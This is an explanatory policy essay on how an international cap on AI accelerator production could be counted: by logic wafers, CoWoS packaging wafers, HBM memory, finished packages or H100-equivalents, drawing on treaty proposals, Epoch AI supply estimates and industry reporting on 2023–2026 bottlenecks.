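# Capping AI chip production by counting CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory

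## How an AI chip is made and what a production cap would count

A production cap on AI chips is an agreed ceiling on the output of AI accelerators over a period such as a year. An AI accelerator is a processor built for training and running AI models; Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples. Proponents of a cap want to slow AI development, or hold it to a pace that governments can supervise, and they target hardware because it is the easiest input to monitor. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) contrasts computing equipment, which is physical and which governments can measure and withhold, with data and algorithms, which anyone can copy.

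It is not obvious what a cap on AI chip production should count, because an accelerator is assembled from several companies' parts and a million small chips may do less computing than a hundred thousand large ones. A cap could count the silicon wafers on which the processors are made, the finished processors, or their computing speed. It could also count output at one of two late, specialised stages of manufacture: CoWoS, a packaging process of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, or high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Few companies can supply either, and each has at times limited the supply of accelerators. In *AI Expansion*, a July 2023 analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) identified CoWoS as the main bottleneck and expected GPU shortages to last into the second quarter of 2024.

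### From wafer to finished package

The computing die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, is made on a logic wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across. Over a few months, TSMC builds transistors and then layers of copper wiring on the wafer, printing each pattern with light in a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines for it. A lithography machine can expose about 858 square millimetres at once, an area called the reticle field, and the dies in leading accelerators fill most of it. A wafer has room for about sixty dies of that size. TSMC tests the dies, cuts them apart and discards the faulty ones. The share that work is called the yield.

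Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips for AI. The main exception they mention is China's emerging domestic supply chain, in which SMIC makes processors for Huawei.

A computing die is of little use without memory fast enough to supply it with data. Nvidia's H100, the 2022 accelerator that many policy papers use as a yardstick, performs 989 trillion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers, and its memory delivers about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. It can therefore perform roughly 295 operations for each byte that arrives, and a program that does fewer leaves arithmetic units idle. A language model answering one user does only one operation per byte, because each 16-bit parameter occupies two bytes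 and is used in one multiplication and one addition. Operators improve the ratio by answering many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them, but memory speed still limits much of what an accelerator does.

HBM is fast because it moves data over many lines at once. An ordinary server memory module uses 64 data lines, while a single HBM stack uses 1,024, or 2,048 in the HBM4 generation. To make a stack, the manufacturer produces dies of DRAM (ordinary working memory) on its own wafers, etches vertical holes through them and fills the holes with copper. It grinds the dies thin, stacks eight or more on a base die that manages data exchange with the processor, bonds them together and tests the result. One bad die or joint can spoil the stack. The H100 carries five working stacks, which hold 80 gigabytes in total. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026)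 lists only three producers: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

Thousands of data lines will not fit on a circuit board, whose wires are too coarse. The interposer solves this. It is a thin layer of very fine wiring that lies under the computing die and the HBM stacks and connects them. Patel and colleagues describe how TSMC makes one in CoWoS-S, the original form of the process:

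1. TSMC takes a blank silicon wafer, etches deep holes into it, lines them with insulation and fills them with copper. The holes stop short of the back of the wafer.
2. On the front it builds several layers of copper wiring, and on top of these a field of tiny copper pillars tipped with solder.
3. Machines place computing dies and HBM stacks, all of which have already passed their tests, face down on the pillars. An oven melts the solder, and resin fills the gaps and covers the dies.
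4. TSMC turns the wafer over and grinds it to a thickness of about 100 micrometres, which exposes the copper in the holes. Power and outside signals will travel through them.
5. It adds larger solder bumps to the back and cuts the wafer into individual packages.
6. Each piece goes onto a substrate, a small multilayer board that connects it to the server's circuit board.

This process gives Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate its name. The interposer contains no transistors, so Patel and colleagues object to the common description of it as a 65-nanometre chip. The industry reports CoWoS capacity in packaging wafers, which are the wafers of interposers. When TSMC cuts a packaging wafer, each piece already holds its processor and memory, so a count at that point covers both. Packaging mistakes are expensive because a failed joint can waste a good computing die and several good HBM stacks.

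A last round of tests then sorts the finished packages by speed and number of working cores. Two packages with the same silicon and memory can therefore leave the factory as different products with different ratings.

TSMC does most of this packaging. Contractors such as ASE and Amkor, which package and test chips for other firms, can do similar work, but Patel and colleagues point out that they have to buy the silicon interposer from a foundry such as UMC. In 2023, ASE, Amkor, Samsung, Intel and the Chinese contractor JCET were all expanding rival processes. Three years later, Koopmanschap and Barten still saw no alternative to CoWoS with comparable scale or yield.

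CoWoS now comes in three main variants, which differ in the interposer. The table gives their sizes and dates from TSMC's *CoWoS* product page.

| Variant | Interposer | Size | In volume production since |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-S | One slab of silicon | Up to 3.3 reticle fields, about 2,700 mm² | 2012 |
| CoWoS-R | Polymer layers with copper wiring | Recommended above 3.3 reticle fields | 2023 |
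| CoWoS-L | Moulded layer with copper wiring and small silicon bridges | 3.5 reticle fields in the first version, and growing | 2024 |

A silicon slab allows the densest wiring, but large ones are hard to make because TSMC has to join several exposures side by side, and large, thin sheets of silicon warp and crack easily. The polymer in CoWoS-R bends a little, which absorbs the strain when the package heats up and its materials expand at different rates, but the copper lines in it can be no finer than two micrometres. CoWoS-L uses silicon only where it is needed most, in small bridges with sub-micrometre wiring that link neighbouring dies, and uses cheaper material elsewhere. Nvidia moved to CoWoS-L with its Blackwell generation, launched in 2024, which puts two computing dies and eight HBM stacks in one package. TSMC lists a 2019 GPU with four HBM stacks on an interposer of a single reticle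 field, so the area under one accelerator has grown several times over. Fewer of the newer accelerators fit on a packaging wafer, but each does far more computing.

### What existing proposals would count

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, sorted the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements or for verifying them. Six of the eight would track chip production. Two would cap it, one by Scher and colleagues and the other by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The sample excludes proposals for a single policy, so other caps may exist. Koopmanschap and Barten mention CoWoS and HBM as a means of tracking chips rather than capping production. They argue that because there are so few suppliers, inspectors could follow every new chip from fabrication to installation, and that governments could halt production altogether if this failed.

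*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives the fuller account of how a cap would work. Governments would first define a "high-performance" AI chip by its computing density, its memory bandwidth or its score on MLPerf, a standard benchmark. Countries or blocs would then divide production quotas among their manufacturers, who would need a licence to produce above set thresholds. The paper bases this system on the annual quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs and the output targets of OPEC, the oil producers' group. It doesn't propose a figure for the quota.

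The paper sets its quota in chips but proposes checking it with a digital ledger of wafer batches, and it gives no conversion from one to the other. If a wafer holds 60 dies, it produces 36 good ones at a yield of 60 percent and 48 at 80 percent. A manufacturer that reported the lower yield but achieved the higher would have 12 undeclared dies from every wafer, even with an accurate wafer ledger. Inspectors would also have to know how many dies go into each product. The paper proposes that they compare the ledger with factory output and shipping data, which would narrow the gap only if those figures were reliable.

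The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) mainly covers how governments could stop large training runs, with production limits as a reserve power. Article VI would let the Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, impose "limits on total annual production of AI chips". The limits are meant to prevent breakout, in which a country accumulates chips, leaves the treaty and builds a dangerous system before others can react. Production could continue at a level that replaces old chips and permits modest growth.

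The article gives no unit for the production limit. The limit could naturally be read as a number of H100-equivalents, a unit that Article II defines as 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit format. The treaty already uses this unit elsewhere, requiring any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or of memory to be kept in a monitored facility. But a literal count of chips would fit the text equally well, and Scher and colleagues leave even the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex.

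A closely related treaty accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. According to the notes to its article on chip production, factories could keep making AI chips under monitoring, because the chips have valuable safe uses. If monitoring and the prevention of smuggling proved infeasible, the fallback would be a ban on all new AI chips. Much of the wording is identical to that of the commentary by Scher and colleagues, so the two documents present one institute's view.

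The most specific figure appears in *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026 and also known as Plan A. It recommends a course for the world up to 2040, centred on an agreement between the United States and China. As the blogger Scott Alexander summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, place auditors in the factories and allow deliveries only to licensed customers, whose data centres each side could inspect.

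Numerical caps come later in the scenario. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage in which countries limit the growth of their robot and computing production to a factor of four a year. In 2032 the United States has a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents, and production permits are scarce and expensive. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, describe a trading system for computing permits that limits growth to one doubling a year. The first rate may refer to hardware and the second to the economy as a whole. The LessWrong reviewer expects dividing the cap to be the hardest part to negotiate, and sees no obvious basis on which China and the United States could agree.

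Plan A therefore counts computing speed. Its cap is also very loose by present standards. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. The 2032 cap for one country is more than two hundred times that number, though the comparison is rough because one newer chip equals several H100s.

None of these proposals sets its limit in packaging wafers, interposer area or HBM. Al Ramiah and colleagues put the machines for HBM and CoWoS on a register of equipment to track. Scher and colleagues would monitor HBM fabrication, testing and packaging along with the making of logic chips. In both plans, tracking packaging and HBM helps inspectors find chips.

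### Four tests for a counting unit

A drafter who wanted to base the quota on CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory would have to compare them with logic wafers, finished accelerators and H100-equivalents. The comparison should cover whether inspectors can measure each unit, how closely it tracks computing power, how much production unrelated to AI it would include, and what AI production it would miss.

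Factories already count wafers, stacks and packages. Computing speed, by contrast, is a rating that depends on the number format. The H100 is rated at 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and roughly twice that with 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues deal with this by borrowing total processing performance, a measure from US export controls that multiplies the operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. The H100 then scores 989 × 16 = 15,824 in the 16-bit format and almost exactly the same in the 8-bit one. Someone still has to confirm that a chip is no faster than its declared rating. US rules of January 2026 for certain chip sales to China require a third-party laboratory to do this, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. A benchmark such as MLPerf is harder to pin down, because better software raises the score of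 an unchanged chip.

A cap on units that are easy to count may not limit total computing power, because each unit can be made more powerful. A quota of a million chips would give designers an incentive to make each chip larger and faster. Wafers have the same weakness, since a newer process fits more computing onto each one, and any quota on packaging or memory would reward designs that get more FLOP/s from each interposer or stack. H100-equivalents avoid the problem because they are defined by computing performance. On memory, Scher and colleagues judge that HBM matters in training but "less than the number of operations per second". They still include a memory threshold of 1,280 gigabytes (the amount in 16 H100s) in their rule for monitored clusters, to stop developers from spreading a forbidden training run over many small groups of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues likewise keep memory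 speed for secondary checks, because they consider such measures too complex and variable for a clear threshold.

The main objection to counting logic wafers is that the processes that make AI dies also make smartphone processors. Scher and colleagues consider the finished chips easy to tell apart, because AI accelerators have large amounts of HBM and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. CoWoS is more specialised than a logic process, but it has never been exclusive to AI. The first CoWoS customer product TSMC lists, from 2012, was a pair of programmable chips from Xilinx, and later ones include networking processors and Fujitsu's A64FX supercomputer processor. A quota on all packaging wafers would include the successors to these products unless the drafters exempted them, and manufacturers could then hide accelerators in the exempt category. How much this matters depends on the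 share of each production stage that AI now uses.

The fourth test concerns leaks, meaning AI computing power produced without counting against the cap. Counting a narrower unit affects less of the unrelated industry but leaves more ways around the cap. A quota on CoWoS would miss accelerators packaged with another company's process, and a quota on HBM would miss those that use ordinary memory. Neither quota would cover factories outside the agreement or chips made before it began.

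The cap would not cover consumer electronics either. Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together, which no government could arrange in secret. Plan A expects this safety margin to shrink if an economic boom multiplies the output of consumer devices. If that output were heading towards twice its present level, Plan A would consider tradable production permits for consumer chips as well, or a redesign that makes the chips unusable for training.

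## Choosing the stage to cap

AI accelerators take up most of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only a small part of its advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI estimated in March 2026 that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90 percent of CoWoS capacity and over 90 percent of HBM supply by value in 2025. They used only about 12 percent of logic wafers from the 3 to 5 nanometre processes, which TSMC uses to make today's leading accelerators. A quota on packaging or memory would therefore cover little besides AI chips, while a quota on those wafers would cover about seven wafers of other chips for each one used in the four designers' accelerators.

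HBM also has very few buyers. According to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), only the handful of companies that design accelerators and similar high-performance chips need it in raw form. CNAS wants the United States to restrict HBM exports to a list of approved designers, and a production cap could use the same list.

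### How Epoch AI estimates the shares

Neither TSMC nor the chip designers publish these shares, so Epoch AI estimates them from company accounts and analysts' reports. It estimates how many accelerators of each type the four designers produced, calculates the wafers, packaging and memory those chips needed, and divides each amount by an estimate of its total supply.

Epoch AI estimates the chip count from sales. Nvidia and AMD report revenue for whole business segments, so Epoch AI assumes a mix of products and divides each product's share of the revenue by its average price. It then adds chips that the companies had made but not sold, since these also used packaging and memory. For example, US export restrictions in April 2025 left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, a model made for the Chinese market.

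Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a formula for each component:

- Logic wafers = accelerators ÷ (sets of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)
- Packaging wafers = accelerators ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)
- HBM spending = accelerators × gigabytes per accelerator × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield appears in all three because a failed package wastes its contents. If 15 packages fit on a packaging wafer and 95 percent of them work, a million accelerators require 1,000,000 ÷ (15 × 0.95), or about 70,000 packaging wafers.

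Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before an accelerator is sold and starts packaging, the step that uses the memory, about eight weeks before the sale. Epoch therefore assigns two-thirds of the packaging and memory in one quarter's sales to the previous quarter.

Epoch AI estimates total supply differently for each component. For wafers, it divides the revenue TSMC reports for each process by an estimated price per wafer. For the last quarter of 2025, $8.01 billion in 3 nm revenue at $20,000 a wafer gives 400,000 wafers. Adding the 10 percent or so of world capacity outside TSMC brings the total to about 445,000. For HBM, Epoch AI relies on Micron's statements that the market was worth about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. TSMC doesn't disclose its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI takes analysts' estimates for the end of each year and assumes steady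 growth in between.

Almost all of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation. A program picks a random value for each price, yield and delay from a plausible range, calculates the shares, and repeats this 10,000 times. Epoch AI reports the median and the range of the middle 90 percent of results.

A quarterly dataset that Epoch AI released in May 2026 gives slightly lower shares than the March estimate. The table shows these shares for 2025, with total supply calculated from Epoch AI's figures.

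| Component | Total supply | Share used by the four designers | Their spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 3 to 5 nm | About 3.8 million wafers | 10% | $7.0 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | About 640,000 packaging wafers | 87% | $8.3 billion |
| HBM | $35 billion | 90% | $31.5 billion |

The difference seems to come mostly from timing. The March estimate compares 2025 chips with supply from a somewhat earlier period, when less of everything was available. In the newer figures, the four designers used about 560,000 packaging wafers but about 380,000 logic wafers, because an interposer is larger than the computing dies it carries.

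The simulation covers only the uncertainty that Epoch AI put into it. The March version draws each value independently, so it would miss an error that pushed several inputs in the same direction. Outside estimates mostly agree with the results. JP Morgan estimates that AMD used 52,000 packaging wafers in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates 55,000. The gap is wider for Google, with JP Morgan at 96,000 and Epoch AI at 81,000, but JP Morgan's figure is for Google's manufacturing partner Broadcom and may include other customers' chips. Some of the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI uses the trade site SemiWiki as a source of capacity figures for the model and also of market shares to check it.

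The 13 percent of CoWoS and 10 percent of HBM that the four did not use also includes some AI production, because Epoch AI does not track Huawei, Meta, Microsoft or several smaller designers. Some of this remainder may also be idle capacity or error. In the last quarter of 2024 the HBM remainder rose to more than a third of supply, most likely because Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before US export controls took effect. AI's share of actual HBM production is probably higher than the table suggests. The table also measures HBM share in dollars, while a quota would count stacks or gigabytes. Prices differ between generations of memory, so the physical share could be somewhat different.

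### Which stage was tightest

When AI already uses nearly all of the supply of a component, chip designers who want more must wait for new capacity. Logic wafers, however, were a "softer constraint" in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), because AI chip designers could outbid other customers for existing production.

Packaging was the first stage to run short, and CNAS agrees with Patel and colleagues that it limited production in 2023. TSMC could process only 13,000 to 16,000 packaging wafers a month at the end of 2023, according to the analysts' estimates that Epoch AI uses. A year later it could process 35,000 to 40,000, still too few to meet demand. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98 percent of CoWoS supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell to between 83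 and 86 percent for the rest of the year as TSMC expanded to about 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month.

The supply of memory tightened as packaging constraints eased. The four designers' share of HBM was 64 to 68 percent throughout 2024, rose to about 85 percent in early 2025 and reached 97 percent in the last quarter. Each new accelerator needed much more memory. Nvidia's B300, the later version of Blackwell, has 288 gigabytes, while the H100 had 80. The export controls of December 2024 had closed most of the Chinese market. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China in a single month just before the controls took effect.

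These quarterly figures are less reliable than the annual ones. In many runs of the simulation, the four designers used more CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025 than existed. The HBM figure for the end of 2025 depends heavily on how Epoch AI dates the stock in Nvidia's year-end accounts. The broad shift from packaging to memory is better supported, since it fits what the suppliers said at the time. SK Hynix and Micron had sold all the HBM they could make in 2025. CoWoS supply also differs by type. In mid-2025 unsold CoWoS-S was reportedly building up while CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs, remained scarce.

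Logic wafers joined memory as the main constraint in 2026. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a March analysis for SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) describe how all the main accelerator families moved to TSMC's 3 nm process at about the same time. TSMC had not built enough factories. According to CNAS, it invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though AI spending rose after ChatGPT launched. It cannot add 3 nm lines quickly because it is short of clean rooms, the dust-free halls that house chipmaking equipment. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its 3 nm lines above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026, and described CoWoS as "tight but easing". They add that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the supply of 3 nm wafers, since packaging lines are useless without dies to package.

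Memory was also in short supply. A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, and Chiam and colleagues expected the ratio to approach four with HBM4. Ordinary DRAM prices had risen so much that makers earned about as much from it as from HBM, or more, so they had little reason to switch more wafers to HBM.

CNAS considers electricity for data centres the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025. This appears to conflict with the account above, but Epoch AI asks which component held back chip production and leaves data centres out, whereas CNAS asks what held back companies that wanted more computing power. Many of those companies lacked a place to plug the chips in. Late in 2025 Microsoft still named energy as its main concern, while OpenAI's executives said early in 2026 that their constraint had moved from power to chips. On 24 March 2026,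 OpenAI's chief operating officer named memory as the chip bottleneck, while a Broadcom manager named TSMC's production capacity.

If power limits AI computing, a production cap slightly below demand would barely slow its growth, because the cap would mainly remove chips that would have sat in storage.

The evidence on packaging in 2026 is mixed even within CNAS's paper. It repeats the phrase "tight but easing", yet it also cites a report that a shortage of CoWoS led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 output from four million chips to three million. Both could be true, because customers reserve capacity in advance, and a company that reserved too little will run short even if total supply is improving.

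Later reports suggest that CoWoS remained short into the last months of 2026. In June, TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cited investors' estimates that supply was about 20 percent below demand and that the gap would narrow to 10 percent by the end of the year. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). He was responding to a question about competition from Intel, and suppliers like to stress demand, but customers' accounts are similar. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that packaging and both of the newest logic processes were in short supply in September. In late October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* described a possible increase that would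 make little sense in a glut. On 9 November, a deputy general manager of the chip designer MediaTek called securing packaging capacity a top priority, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged CoWoS*.

Logic wafers were no easier to get. Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow (郑 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). On this evidence, packaging was less of a bottleneck in late 2026 than in early 2025, but buyers still could not simply order more.

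### Whether scarcity is a reason to cap a stage

If governments decide to cap whichever stage is scarcest, a different stage could be scarcest by the time they negotiate an international agreement. The scarcest stage was packaging in 2023 and memory in late 2025, and in 2026 it is probably 3 nm wafers. Capping the scarcest stage also has a more basic problem, which a small example with invented numbers illustrates.

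Suppose that in one year the world's factories can make logic dies for 12 million accelerators, package 11 million and supply memory for 10 million. Without a cap they produce 10 million, because memory runs out first. If governments want to limit output to 8 million, they can set the quota at 8 million sets of dies, packages or sets of memory. Output is the same in each case, as long as every accelerator needs all three, because the capped stage becomes the scarcest even if it wasn't before.

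Suppose another company can package 2 million accelerators with a process that the quota does not cover. A packaging quota of 8 million would then allow 10 million accelerators in total, as many as with no cap. The quota must cover an input that accelerators cannot be made without, so its drafters have to estimate how much production could move to a substitute, and how soon.

Past shortages are some evidence that substitutes for CoWoS are slow to arrive. Buyers struggled to get enough of it for much of the period from 2023 to 2026 and had good reason to look for alternatives, yet nearly every major AI chip still used it in 2026. Some buyers did find alternatives. Chiam and colleagues mention that Nvidia had Amkor package H200 accelerators for China, and that Google and Amazon were adopting a rival Intel process to different degrees. In July 2026, Chen described in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills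 demand across the semiconductor supply chain* how the shortage was pushing orders towards other foundries and packaging firms.

A cap would probably speed up the development of substitutes for CoWoS. CNAS explains that chipmakers are reluctant to expand during a shortage because they have often finished new factories just as demand collapsed. Anyone who invests in a rival to CoWoS faces a similar risk, since TSMC may end the shortage first. TSMC increased its CoWoS capacity nearly fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025. A lasting treaty quota would largely remove that risk, because CoWoS would stay scarce for years and accelerators outside the count would sell at a premium the whole time. Substitutes would therefore probably come faster than the record from 2023 to 2026 suggests.

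One practical advantage of capping the scarcest stage is that it leaves the least idle capacity to watch. In the example, a quota of 8 million leaves idle capacity for 3 million packages but only 2 million sets of memory. Idle lines make cheating easier because a manufacturer can start them up without building new ones.

This advantage may not last in packaging, where capacity grows fast. TSMC's CoWoS output will reportedly reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, and packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). A new logic factory takes two to four years, according to CNAS. When TSMC announced another 3 nm factory in Taiwan in October 2026, it planned to begin volume production there in the first half of 2028 (张, *台积电法说会*). A country that left the agreement, or built a hidden plant,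 could probably add packaging lines much sooner than advanced logic lines. Memory falls in between, because new memory factories also take years but existing DRAM factories can shift wafers from ordinary memory to HBM.

The speed of construction is an argument for capping logic wafers, whichever component is currently short. How strong that argument is depends on whether the other objection to counting wafers, that most of them are unrelated to AI, still holds.

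### AI's growing share of 3 nm wafers

Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027, about the same as the four designers' share of CoWoS in 2025. Until recently, the 3 nm process was used mainly for phone and personal computer chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use an improved version of the 5 nm process, but its next generation, Rubin, uses 3 nm.

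It would be wrong to read these numbers as a rise from 12 percent to 60 percent in a year, because the two estimates measure different things:

| | Epoch AI | Chiam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2025 | 2026 and 2027 |
| Wafers in the total | All 3 to 5 nm wafers worldwide | TSMC's 3 nm wafers |
| Chips that count as AI | Accelerators of four designers | Accelerators, the ordinary processors that run their servers, and networking chips |
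| Basis | Reconstruction from past sales | Forecast of supply and demand |
| AI share | 10 to 12% | Just under 60%, then 86% |

The choice of total has the largest effect on AI's share. The four designers used about 380,000 advanced logic wafers in 2025, which was 10 percent of the 3 to 5 nm total. World output of 3 nm wafers alone was about 1.4 million. If all the designers' wafers had been 3 nm, AI's share of 3 nm output would have been about 27 percent with no increase in accelerator production. Part of the jump in 2026 comes from this kind of shift between processes. The rest comes from growth in AI production and from the server and networking chips, which a cap on accelerators would not count.

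If the forecast proves right, a quota on 3 nm wafers in 2027 would affect few phones, which still weakens the objection to counting wafers. But designers could easily get round a quota on 3 nm alone. They could stay on the 5 nm process, which Nvidia already uses for Blackwell, and Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin throughout 2026. They could also move to 2 nm, as AMD is doing for the computing dies of its MI400. In the third quarter of 2026, the 3 nm process brought in 33 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue, the 5 nm process 28 percent and the 2 nm process 8 percent. TSMC is also converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm, so the split of capacity between the processes is not fixed.

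A workable wafer quota would have to include all three, so it would again cover phone chips. Some of the expected rise to 86 percent comes from phone makers moving from 3 nm to 2 nm, which shifts the unrelated production to another process without reducing it. The objection is therefore weaker than Epoch AI's 12 percent suggests, but much stronger than the 86 percent suggests.

Exempting phone processors would create a different difficulty, because a manufacturer could declare accelerator wafers as phone wafers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 437,000 3 nm wafers TSMC intended for smartphones in 2026 would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7 chips. This is a fair measure of what a manufacturer could gain from the fraud. Inspectors could catch it, since TSMC has to print either phone processors or accelerators on a wafer and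 cannot change them afterwards, but they would have to examine chip designs as well as count wafers.

Chiam and colleagues add that the extra dies would be useless without more memory and advanced packaging. This is the best argument for capping the two later stages. A quota on HBM or CoWoS would count accelerators made from those dies whatever the manufacturer had called the wafers, as long as the dies could not go to an uncounted packaging process or use another kind of memory.

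But packaging may not stay so closely tied to accelerators. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that demand for processors to run AI agents will raise AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027. If many of these processors are general-purpose server chips, a quota on packaging wafers will start to cover products other than accelerators, while 3 nm wafers are going mostly to AI.

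## Defining a unit of packaging output

A packaging quota set in wafers would not fix the number of working accelerators, because a wafer may hold thirty accelerators or three, depending on their size, and some of them fail. Wafers are the obvious unit because CoWoS capacity figures count them as they enter the line, but TSMC is preparing a version of the process that uses rectangular panels instead of round wafers.

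A drafter could count wafers entering the line, good wafers leaving it, interposer area, or finished packages.

| Unit | Source of the number | Point in the process | Effect of failed packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging wafers started | Log of the packaging line | Entry to the line | None |
| Good packaging wafers finished | Line log and test results | After cutting and testing | Depends on the rule for a partly good wafer |
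| Interposer area | Design drawing, multiplied by a count of pieces | Any time after the design is final | Depends on whether failed pieces count |
| Finished packages | Results of the final test | Just before shipping | They drop out of the count |

TSMC would not hold all of these records. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*, SPIL, a subsidiary of the contractor ASE, has licensed CoWoS-S and owns the equipment to package an H100. The quota therefore has to apply to the process wherever it takes place, not only in TSMC's factories.

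### Failed and unfinished packages

A count of wafer starts includes packages that fail. Epoch AI assumes that between 65 and 95 percent of Nvidia's B200 packages survive CoWoS-L packaging. If a wafer has places for 15 packages, a quota of 100,000 wafer starts allows 975,000 working accelerators at a 65 percent yield and 1,425,000 at 95 percent. A manufacturer that improved its process enough to move from the lower yield to the higher one would produce 46 percent more accelerators under the same quota. Yields have since risen. A TSMC vice president said in August 2026 that they were above 98 percent for packages of 5.5 reticle fields and as high as 99 percent for some products, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). That leaves little room for further gains, although yields could fall and recover again each time TSMC introduces a larger package.

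Packages fail one at a time, so a wafer can come out with 13 good packages and two bad ones, and a rule that counts good wafers has to define which wafers are good. It could count every wafer that reaches the cutting stage, which gives nearly the same number as counting wafer starts. Or it could divide the total number of good packages by the number that fit on a wafer, which amounts to counting packages.

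A count of packages that pass the final test most closely matches what customers can use, since nobody can recover the dies or memory from a failed package. But it gives the manufacturer a reason to report working packages as failures, which a quota on packages started would not.

The choice of unit also determines whether the cap counts accelerators already in progress when it begins. Epoch AI assumes eight weeks between packaging and sale, so at the late-2025 rate of about 70,000 wafers a month, roughly 130,000 wafers' worth of accelerators are in progress at any time. A quota on starts would leave all of them out of the first year's count, while a quota on finished packages would include them but could let a country fill its lines with nearly finished packages before leaving the agreement.

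Even "finished package" needs a physical definition, because Nvidia has changed what it means by a GPU. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI explains that he counted the two dies in each package separately, so the company had shipped 3 million packages. SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia would count this way from its Rubin generation onwards.

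### How many packages fit on a wafer

A packaging wafer is 300 millimetres across, so its area is π × 150² = 70,686 square millimetres. Dividing that by the area of one interposer gives an upper limit on the number of packages per wafer. A reticle field measures 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres.

| Interposer size | Area | Upper limit from area | Whole pieces that fit in a grid | Share of wafer used |
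|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticle fields | 2,831 mm² | 24 | 16 | 64% |
| 5.5 reticle fields | 4,719 mm² | 14 | 9 | 60% |
| 9.5 reticle fields | 8,151 mm² | 8 | 5 | 58% |
| 14 reticle fields | 12,012 mm² | 5 | 3 | 51% |

The grid figures assume that TSMC leaves a 3-millimetre rim unused and lines up the interposers in straight rows and columns. They also assume that each interposer has whatever proportions fit best, provided its length is at most five-thirds of its width. At 5.5 reticle fields, nine square interposers form a square block 206 millimetres wide. The block's diagonal is 291 millimetres, which just fits within the usable diameter of 294 millimetres, and the curved strips at the sides are too narrow for a tenth interposer.

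Four interposers of 14 reticle fields each, arranged in a two-by-two block, would have a diagonal of at least 310 millimetres, more than the width of the wafer. Three fit side by side if each measures about 85 by 141 millimetres, but only two fit if they are square. Staggering the rows sometimes makes room for one more.

*Packaging the AI Frontier* (Futurum Group, 2026) reports that interposers of eight reticle fields use about 60 percent of a wafer. A manager at Intel's foundry business contributed to the paper, and Intel benefits from a low figure because it sells a rival process. But the geometry supports the figure, since six such interposers fit on a wafer and cover 58 percent of it.

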